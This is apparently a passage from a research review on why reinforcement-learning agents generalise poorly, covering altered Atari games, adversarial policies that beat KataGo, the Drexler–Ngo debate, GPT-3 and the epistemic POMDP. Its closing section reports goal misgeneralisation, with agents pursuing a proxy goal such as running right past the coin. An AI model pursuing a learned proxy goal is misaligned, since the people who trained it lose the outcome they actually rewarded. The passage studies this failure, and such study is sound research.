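For comparison, the researchers recruited 128 people online (the paper's results section gives 134), none of them chosen for skill at games. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed and the agents' scores fell further than the humans' did.

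The next table shows scores for three of the algorithms on the original game and on an altered version. DQN is DeepMind's early deep-learning algorithm for Atari, PPO is a widely used general-purpose algorithm, and IMPALA is a DeepMind algorithm designed to learn from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
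| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, crossing was trivial, but DQN never got the chicken across. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Agents learn to collect points by punching the monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, so they earn almost nothing when the monkeys are removed. Some of that drop was inevitable because removing the monkeys also removes a source of points, but human players' scores rose after the same change.

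IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from the picture on the screen. Its average score on the altered games stayed above human level, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and the other algorithms lost even more. Professional testers set the human level by playing the original games, so IMPALA's average does not show that it would beat people on the altered versions. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting and learning from experience made it more robust, but they did not test this.

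Agents that receive information about objects on the screen, such as their positions, were less fragile in that colour changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The best of these agents, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests. Its performance fell by about 20% overall, the smallest drop of any agent in the study, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

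The researchers selected the 15 variations for the human comparison partly because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. The comparison therefore shows that such variations exist for a wide range of games, but not how an agent would do on a variation picked at random. Some other variations helped the agents. In Star Gunner, for instance, freezing the flying enemies almost quadrupled DQN's score. People always played the original game first, so practice may explain part of their improvement, but it cannot explain why agents with weeks of practice did so much worse.

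### Shortcuts, and the case of Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so an agent can usually estimate the ball's height by watching that paddle. Blüml and colleagues explain that earlier work had found Pong agents doing this. The paddle's position is a shortcut, a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

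Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent's choices had not made the problem obvious. For Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball properly. HackAtari provided a better test by keeping the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so a player who watches it should have no trouble. Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. DQN, for example, went from a 19-point lead, roughly a 21–2 win, to a 15-point deficit. IMPALA still won, with its lead shrinking only from 9 points to 6.

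In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses after rewriting Atari games from scratch, which let them change the rules directly instead of editing the console's memory. On 15 selected games, PPO agents performed worse on most altered versions, including simplified ones. The earlier failures are therefore unlikely to have been a side effect of memory editing. But the experiment tested only one algorithm, from 2017, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some alterations may change the goal or the difficulty, which makes scores hard to compare.

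Learning to predict how a game unfolds may not stop an agent from relying on shortcuts. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined the predictive models that five such agents had learned and found failures in all five when an outside policy chose the moves. An agent can apparently play Pong well with a model that is reliable only for its own style of play.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) made Atari agents more robust to unfamiliar changes by hiding everything on the screen except the relevant objects. But someone has to decide what is relevant, and this may differ between tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robots, whose policies can learn to associate a task with a particular scene or camera position. Removing a camera's images may break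 the association, but the robot may need those images for another task. More training data helps only if it varies what the robot wrongly relies on.

### Unusual opponents: the attacks on KataGo

A new opponent is the smallest of the five distances, but it led to one of the most surprising failures. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in the early 2020s, plays far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it learned through self-play and search.

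Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers froze KataGo's network so that it could not learn, and let the adversary consult the network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary found a weakness that a simple hand-written rule could fix, and it then lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness that was much harder to remove.

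Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

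The adversary is a weak Go player that human amateurs can beat. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the decisive loss. KataGo had rarely needed to judge such positions correctly, because its usual opponent was a copy of itself that misjudged them too.

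Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win practically no games against such programs. People could use the attack much more effectively. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way. The human attackers took an idea from games against one opponent and adapted it to others, a kind of transfer that the programs lacked.

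### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to protect a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each defended version, since a real attacker would also adapt.

The first defence was to train KataGo on positions that arise in the attack. From December 2022, its developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from such positions. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won up to 92% of games after further training, which used 8% as much computation as the defence. A KataGo version from May 2024, which had trained on such positions for longer, still lost 56% of its games to a new adversary at 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary found a different kind of weakness.

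For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds when it could search. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the defence did make attacks harder. The adversary from the ninth round, though, still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

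The third defence changed the type of neural network. Most leading Go programs use a type that processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might cause them to misread large patterns. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which does not have this restriction, but it lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it. They conclude that the usual network type is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore.

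Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the original one. An amateur can learn the general idea and easily defend against all of them. The defended programs learned to handle the many examples they trained on but remained vulnerable to the next variant. The comparison with humans is unfair to the programs in one respect, because the adversaries trained against a frozen opponent that could not learn from its losses, while a human professional would probably notice the trick after a few games.

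### The objection that nobody asked these agents to generalise

Most of the agents in these tests earned no extra reward in training for learning what the tests measured. In ordinary Pong, for example, an agent gets the same reward whether it tracks the ball or the opponent's paddle. Hu and colleagues similarly find it unsurprising that an agent plays randomly in a situation very different from its training. On this view, the experiments show that agents learn what they need to earn reward, and a designer who wants them to learn more should train them on tasks that require it.

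The usual reply is that nobody trained the human players to generalise either. The people in Blüml and colleagues' study had played one version of a game for about half an hour, and most of them did better on the altered version. This is a strong argument against taking a superhuman score as evidence of human-like understanding. But it does not show that training on reward causes the problem, because the people and the agents started with very different knowledge. The participants were adults who knew what roads and cars are, so they could see at once that stationary cars are easier to avoid. The agents had started from random weights and had only ever experienced one game.

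The objection is also less convincing for the defended Go programs, because their training included many forms of the attack and rewarded them for resisting it. CoinRun and Procgen support the objection more, because agents trained on thousands of levels did learn to play new ones. Both results may have the same explanation, which is that training on varied examples produces skill within the range of those examples but not necessarily outside it. If so, an agent for paid work would need either training varied enough to cover the work or a good deal of relevant knowledge before its training on reward begins. Researchers have since pursued more varied training by generating many different game worlds.

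## 2019 to 2020: The argument over two routes to advanced AI

After game agents succeeded at narrow tasks, researchers disagreed about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Some expected the task-based approach to be enough, while others thought AGI would need the generalisation-based approach.

### Drexler's case for many services

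Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large enough collection of task-specific systems could amount to general intelligence. He described AI as a set of services, each performing a task such as translating a text, recognising a face or beating Go masters. Large services draw on smaller ones. A self-driving car, for example, relies on services for perception, planning and guidance.

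A fixed collection of services couldn't handle new kinds of requests, so Drexler includes services that develop other services. They interpret a customer's request, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler treats general intelligence as the general capacity to develop services, which belongs to the whole pool. The translation system, for example, never has to design an aircraft, because other services can build a system that does.

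Drexler expected AI development to accelerate. He argued that advances in AI would gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so each improvement would help to produce the next. In 2019, programs were already searching for better neural network designs, though Drexler acknowledged that people had to define the range of designs to search, and would have to for some time.

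The first step assumes much of what is in dispute. If systems trained on one task at a time cannot do some jobs, this kind of automation will not cover all human tasks, and AI research may be one of those it leaves out. Drexler saw no such barrier and held that theoretical physics and spacecraft design, as tasks for AI, do not differ fundamentally from translating languages or learning games.

Drexler's specialized systems could still have a great deal of knowledge. A translation service might train on an enormous range of text and benefit from knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, as long as it used that knowledge only to translate. Drexler was separating how much knowledge a system has from how many jobs it does. That distinction became harder to maintain a year later, when a single network trained on text turned out to do many jobs.

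### Ngo's two approaches

The terms "task-based" and "generalisation-based" come from a 2020 report on AGI safety by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who later discussed it in a podcast interview (Filan 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. His examples are the StarCraft, Dota and Go agents, which perform well only on tasks where they have a lot of experience. His examples of the generalisation-based approach are GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI language models that learned to predict text and could then do other language tasks.

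Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played opponents with different styles, which could count as one task or as two with some transfer between them. Playing itself and playing those opponents are very similar, but Ngo expected AI systems to do many economically important tasks mainly by generalising from experience with very different ones. This would require far better generalisation than RL systems had at the time.

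### The analogy with human learning

People already do this, and Ngo uses them to show that the generalisation-based approach can work. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution "trained" the human species. It gave people the ability to learn quickly, to process what they see and control their movements, and to deal with one another.
2. Childhood trains each individual further. Children refine these skills, learn to speak and read, and pick up detailed knowledge of modern society.
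3. Almost none of this learning takes place on the economically useful tasks that adults perform.
4. Adults nevertheless perform those tasks well, so they must be reusing skills and knowledge they gained elsewhere.
5. Developers could therefore train an AI system on tasks with plenty of data, even if these look nothing like the eventual job, until it has skills that the job needs. An agent that learned to follow instructions in a simulated world, for instance, might acquire the planning and learning abilities to adapt quickly to real work.

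Ngo particularly credits abstraction, the ability to notice structure that different situations share, because it saves people from learning about each one separately.

The third step is a little too strong. Schools teach reading and arithmetic, which many jobs use directly, and a surgeon trains for years on tasks very close to her job. But even a surgeon's training is very short by the standards of RL. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to master one game with 17 heroes, so people must rely a great deal on what they learned before.

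A more serious limitation is that the analogy shows such transfer is possible, but not which training would produce it in a neural network. Ngo considered whether general intelligence needed some special feature of human history, such as a social "arms race" in which people had to keep outwitting one another. He thought developers could recreate most such features in artificial environments, and concluded that AI would very probably reach this level of generality eventually.

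### Jobs with too little data to train on

Ngo was confident that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He thought it might also automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data, but he doubted it would work for jobs where they could not.

Ngo's main example is running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments and how all of this will change over decades. Developers cannot simulate this much of the world as they simulate a game. They also cannot rely on real examples, because there are few chief executives to learn from and RL often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. Ngo allowed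 that an enormous effort, assisted by other task-based systems, might eventually succeed, but he expected generalisation to succeed long before that.

That enormous effort is close to what Drexler had proposed, so the disagreement is about how much automated development would help. It could reduce the engineering work for each new service and pool experience from many copies of a system, as when developers use data from a fleet of cars to improve the software in each one. But neither creates a million examples of a company being run well. An automated developer that could build a good AI chief executive from a few hundred examples would have to make up for the missing data with knowledge from other tasks. That would be transfer, even if it took place in the automated developer and the finished product did only one job.

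### Easy paths and hard paths

If transfer is necessary, developers need to know what kind of training leads to it. Ngo discussed this question two months before his report, in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, training moves downhill in small steps and can get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest.

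Training might therefore never find a generally intelligent system, even in an environment where such a system would achieve the lowest loss, because every path of decreasing loss leads first to a narrow trick that works well enough. Under what Ngo calls the easy paths hypothesis, general intelligence greatly outperforms the alternatives in many environments, and ordinary training can readily reach it there. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many separate tasks, so developers would have to find the special features that keep a system from settling into narrow skills.

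Ngo took hard paths seriously because researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, and each time they got an agent with narrow skills. He argued that this was to be expected, because training always scores a system on particular tasks, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for solving them in a way that also works on very different ones. Researchers use regularisation techniques to discourage a network from simply memorising its training examples. Ngo expected these to help, but it was unclear whether they could produce anything like the human ability to do mathematics, which evolution never selected for.

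Ngo argues that our own existence tells us very little about how hard it is to produce general intelligence. This is a reply to the natural objection that it can't be that hard, since humans became generally intelligent without anyone designing their environment. General intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with animal life, or on one in a billion. Anyone who wonders which is true must live on a planet where it did evolve, so their own history looks the same to them in both cases. Our existence therefore proves that a suitable environment can exist, but not that such environments are common.

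One could still study whether the human environment had unusual features. Ngo lists several candidates, including large social groups, cooked meat, hunting that required coordination, long childhoods, and fingers and voices capable of fine control. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, a suitable training environment could be hard to design.

He also proposes a thought experiment in which some animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, at no cost in weight or energy, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so while its body stays the same. Ngo expects that most species would not reach advanced mathematics, because they are too solitary to benefit much from communication or their bodies cannot use complex tools. This is only a guess, and he warns that even this test is not independent of the human case, since other animals share much of our evolutionary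 history. One reader summarised his argument as being about elephants, which have big brains and social lives but never evolved human-level intelligence. Ngo corrected the summary, saying that this is weak evidence because, if elephants had evolved such intelligence, they would now be asking why primates had not.

The point about our existence removes a reason to believe in easy paths without supporting hard ones. The case for hard paths rests mainly on the record of game agents, whose designers had chosen environments to produce strong play. AI developers also have an advantage over evolution because they can give a system human language from the start. Ngo accepted this but thought other helpful features, such as flexible tool use, would be hard to simulate.

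### Branwen's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a lack of environments was not holding the field back. Branwen argued that Go had not been hard for lack of a good simulator, and that more Atari games would not have helped agents with difficult ones such as Montezuma's Revenge. Procgen could already generate as many levels as anyone wanted. Even for GPT-3, collecting text was not the difficulty, and OpenAI had not trained on all the text it had even once. Branwen doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was finding things to train on.

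Ngo answered that these examples show what limits progress on existing environments, whereas he was asking whether better environments would bring researchers closer to AGI. An agent that got a perfect score on every Atari game might still be unable to do anything else. He suggested imagining that the field suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. If researchers would not know what to apply these to, he argued, environments will become a bottleneck unless someone works on them. He conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades.

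Both could be right, because Branwen was describing the present and Ngo was mostly making a forecast. Ngo's forecast has held up fairly well, since AI companies now put considerable effort into building simulated workplaces for training agents. But Branwen's position gained support almost immediately from GPT-3, which had learned from ordinary text that nobody had designed as a training environment.

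### Why GPT-3 changed minds

Before GPT-3, researchers usually made a language model good at a task by pretraining it on text and then fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its weights on examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, note that this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. They also warn that fine-tuning a large model on a narrow set of examples makes it more likely to exploit accidental patterns in them, much as the Atari agents relied on shortcuts.

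GPT-3 had only the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict the next piece of text. The researchers tested it without changing its weights. For translation, for instance, they wrote a prompt with some English sentences and their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, and let the model continue. They called a test "few-shot" when the prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and "zero-shot" when it held only an instruction.

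On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an earlier model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0, so fine-tuning still had a large advantage. GPT-3 also had odd weaknesses. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

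GPT-2 had shown only a hint of this. Brown and colleagues describe its results as far inferior to those of fine-tuned models, so Ngo was generous in crediting it with state-of-the-art results on many language tasks without fine-tuning. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, compared with 90.7 for the best fine-tuned model. The two models worked in much the same way, but GPT-3 had over 100 times as many weights and was trained on far more text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that new abilities had come from scale alone.

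Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, had expected AGI later than many of his colleagues did, and his belief in hard paths was a central reason. Because of GPT-3, he gave more weight to the possibility that designing the environment would not be so hard, and he shortened his forecast. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments mattered less than he had thought.

He was still not convinced that predicting text was enough. In the discussion below *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, he compared GPT-3 to AlphaGo because both did very well at their tasks, arguably without being able to reason. He considered GPT-3 much weaker evidence of this than AlphaGo, but thought that training on language alone might well plateau before it produced a model that could reason. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, thought that the text was adequate but GPT-3 had the wrong architecture.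 Later models don't settle whether training on text alone is enough, because developers added RL to pretraining to improve the models' reasoning.

Pretraining is still central in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from his figures that the loss of OpenAI's models on unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

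### Wide coverage or transfer?

GPT-3 may not be a clear case of transfer, because the web already contains trivia quizzes with answers, sentences with their translations, and reading exercises. A model that learns to predict such pages is practising those tasks, even if nobody has labelled them as tasks. GPT-3 might then resemble Gato, except that nobody has a list of the tasks GPT-3 practised, which makes it hard to find a task that is certainly new to the model.

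Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns it saw in training. They did check the narrower question of whether the test questions themselves appeared in the training text. Such overlap made little difference on most tests, although they marked a few results as doubtful. But this check would not detect whether a model can do well on a new quiz question because it has seen thousands of other quizzes.

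The translation results suggest that coverage matters a great deal. By word count, 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. Translating from Romanian into English, it scored 39.5 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations, almost equal to the 39.9 of the best system trained for the purpose. Translating from English into Romanian, it scored 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best such system. Both directions require knowing both languages, but only the second requires writing good Romanian. Brown and colleagues suggest that the low score in Romanian could also be due to the way GPT-3 splits words into pieces, because OpenAI had developed that scheme for almost entirely English text.

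GPT-3's arithmetic is evidence that it did more than recall its training text. It could add two-digit numbers reliably and got a significant fraction of four- and five-digit problems right. There are ten billion ways to add two numbers below 100,000. At about 20 characters each, these sums would take up 200 gigabytes, over a third of the 570 gigabytes of text that GPT-3 trained on. The web cannot plausibly contain most of them, so GPT-3 must have learned something about how to add. But the web does contain plenty of addition, so this was transfer from some sums to other sums.

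The researchers also invented tasks that they thought unlikely to appear in the training text, such as unscrambling the letters of a word or using a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition. GPT-3 showed some skill at these when given a single example. This is better evidence of transfer, but dictionaries follow definitions with example sentences, so the made-up word task fit a familiar pattern. GPT-3 could clearly handle new cases of familiar kinds of task and work out from a prompt which kind was wanted. It is much less clear whether it could do a kind of task that its training text did not contain.

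When web text covers a task, the distinction may matter little to someone who only wants the work done, because developers do not have to build an environment for the task either way. That removes much of the expense of the task-based approach. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about work that people seldom write down. There are many books about running a company, for example, but very few complete records of what an executive knew, what she decided and how it turned out. If GPT-3's abilities came mostly from coverage, more text of the same sort would do little to teach a model that part of her job.

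## 2021: Why training on reward produces specialists

Ngo pointed out in 2020 that training always scores a system on particular tasks. In 2021, researchers explained more precisely why this produces narrow agents. An agent that does its training tasks perfectly may still handle new ones poorly. Even if its skills do carry over, it may use them for the wrong purpose.

### What the training score leaves out

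RL adjusts a policy to raise its training score, which is its average return on the training contexts. A user cares about the average over all the contexts the agent might meet, and training leaves most of those out. If two policies have the same training score, the score does not distinguish between them, even if one is useless everywhere else. A skill that would only help on other tasks adds nothing to the score, and training tends to remove it if it takes extra time or lowers reward on the training tasks.

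Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, using mazes from Procgen. They hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position, and they gave it a memory. An agent could solve any such maze by exploring, but after training on 128 mazes, this one had memorised routes instead. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones.

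RL must have some further difficulty, because an image classifier also trains on a limited set of examples and usually recognises new pictures fairly well.

### The robot zookeeper

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks where the otters are. The robot trains in a limited number of zoos and learns to read all their maps perfectly. Suppose it then reads 80% of unfamiliar maps correctly.

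| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Read the map | 100% | 80% |
| Look through the windows | 95% | 95% |

Training leads the robot to use the map, because in the training zoos the map works 100% of the time and looking through the windows works 95% of the time. In new zoos, the robot then finds the otters less often than it would by looking through the windows. With enough training zoos, it might read more than 95% of new maps correctly, which would make the map the better choice there too.

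The map is correct in every zoo, so it is not a shortcut like the opponent's paddle in Pong. The robot fails because it cannot read every new map, and it can get a perfect training score without learning what to do when it is unsure.

### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state, like a card player who cannot see the other hands. The zoo does not seem to be a case of this, since the map shows everything. But if the robot cannot read the map reliably, the otters might as well be hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating what the agent does not know as a hidden part of the state. They call the result an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). It works as follows:

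1. Start with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. A world M is a complete Markov decision process that covers every context, including those outside training. For the zookeeper, each world is one way in which the marks on maps could correspond to the locations of otters.
2. Update these probabilities using the training evidence D, which gives P(M | D). A few training zoos leave many worlds possible.
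3. At the start of each episode, draw one world at random according to P(M | D). The agent acts in that world until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent sees only s.

Their proposition is that a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

expected test return of π = sum over all worlds M of P(M | D) × (return of π in M)

This assumes that the initial probabilities were right. The proof is short because both sides average the same returns with the same weights. The proposition is useful because it lets researchers apply what they already know about POMDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state, and standard RL looks for a policy like this. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are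 evidence about the hidden part of the state. An agent without memory may do best by acting partly at random.

In the epistemic POMDP there is one true environment, but the agent has not seen enough of it to know which of the possible worlds it is in. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on this framework, contrasts it with meta-RL, in which an agent actually faces a range of different tasks.

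Ghosh and colleagues also show that a policy that ignores this uncertainty can do worse than acting at random, even when it is almost certain to be the best policy. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in a world that is 99% likely, and loses 199 points per step in the only alternative. Always taking it is optimal in the likely world, but loses an average of 1 point per step across the two worlds (0.99 − 1.99 = −1). Choosing at random between this action and doing nothing loses an average of only half a point.

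### Guessing again

Ghosh and colleagues' second example is an experiment in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to pick one of ten labels. The episode ends when it picks the right one, and each wrong guess loses it a point before it tries again with the same picture. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN. On new pictures, it either got the label right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit of 20 guesses.

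An example with invented numbers shows how much this lowers the score. Suppose that the first guess is right for 80% of new pictures, that guesses are unlimited, and that each point lost counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. (RL commonly gives later rewards less weight in this way, and the 0.9 is called the discount factor.) Repeating a wrong guess forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. This happens for 20% of pictures, so the average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the agent instead tries another label after a mistake, and the second guess is always right, the average loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Even picking labels at random after the first mistake would reduce the average loss to about 1.05.

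On the training pictures, the first guess is always right, so all three strategies incur no penalty and get the same training score. An algorithm that treats the picture as the complete state also has no basis for changing its answer, because the picture has not changed.

In the experiment, guessing at random after a mistake worked better than the policy DQN had learned. So did a process of elimination, which tries the labels from most to least likely and is the optimal policy in the epistemic POMDP. An agent without memory can't keep track of which labels it has tried, so it does best by randomizing its guesses. If one label is 80% likely and another 20%, and later mistakes count as much as early ones, it should choose the first label two thirds of the time.

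This may help explain why adding randomness to actions helped CoinRun agents do better on new levels. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that such general-purpose randomness can also fail badly, because an agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Over a long series of choices, a little noise at every step will almost certainly ruin a plan the agent already knows is good.

### LEEP and its successor

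Nobody can list all the worlds consistent with an agent's experience of a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It draws four overlapping samples of the training levels, each standing in for one possible world, and trains a policy on each with PPO. The agent acts on a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives each action and rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. During training, LEEP penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

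For example, suppose there are two policies. One goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the other goes left 20% of the time and right 80%. The highest probability is 90% for left and 80% for right, which rescale to 53% and 47%. The agent therefore strongly favors an action when its policies agree on it, but chooses almost at random when they disagree.

After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and about equally well on a fourth. Adding policies also helped. In *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, one policy solved about 51% of new mazes, two about 59%, four about 65% and eight about 69%.

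Zisselman and colleagues later tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, and it did worse than PPO on new levels of 13 of them. In some of these games it had barely learned the training levels either, so poor transfer was not the problem there. LEEP divides the same amount of practice among four policies, which probably slows its learning. With twice as much training, it beat PPO on five of the ten games they tested this way.

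Zisselman and colleagues also found that exploring is a better way to act under uncertainty. They trained a policy solely to visit as many different states as possible. After training on 200 mazes, its score was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while the score of an agent trained to reach the goal was 38.8% lower. They suggest that exploring is harder to memorise because it is more varied than heading for a reward. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten policies to seek reward and follows them when enough agree. Otherwise it explores for a while. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in two games, Maze and Heist (a maze with locked doors and coloured keys).

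| Game | PPO, training → new levels | LEEP, training → new levels | ExpGen, training → new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 91 → 56 | 94 → 66 | 96 → 83 |
| Heist | 61 → 24 | 71 → 45 | 94 → 74 |

When the researchers replaced exploration with random moves, the agent solved only 62% of new mazes, so most of the improvement came from purposeful exploration. The method needed a different agreement threshold for each game. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration is dangerous where a wrong action can lead to disaster. This would be a serious limitation in many jobs. For example, a bookkeeping agent can't send a payment to every account to find out which is correct.

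### The same argument for language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply this account to language models that learn through RL to write out their reasoning before answering. They prove that a model can achieve the best possible score under standard RL by memorising the answers to its training problems. To show that this can happen in practice, they limited a model's responses to 32 tokens (pieces of words). The model learned to skip the reasoning. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model with a 1,024-token limit, but it did poorly on new problems.

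Zhang and colleagues also prove that a policy that adapts to what it finds out can do exponentially better than one that does not. *ECHO* (2026) contains a similar theorem: for any number of steps d, there is a task on which an adaptive agent always succeeds, while an agent that ignores the evidence it has gathered succeeds at most 2^(1−d) of the time, or 1 in 512 for ten steps.

The researchers designed these tasks to make the difference as large as possible, and it was much smaller on ordinary mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' method trains a model to weigh several candidate answers and switch between them. Across three models, its average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a standard RL method. The gain may be small partly because the theorems assume the agent gets feedback on its attempts, which a model working on a new mathematics problem usually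 does not. Standard RL also raised one model's average on the test problems from 25.6% to 58.4%, so training does not always lead a model to memorise, even if memorising would earn a perfect training score.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different failure, in which an agent remains skilful in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

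The best agents in the earlier CoinRun experiments solved 98% of new levels, but the coin was at the right end of those levels too, so the score doesn't show whether the agents had learned to reach the coin or to move right.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

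In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for, apparently because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

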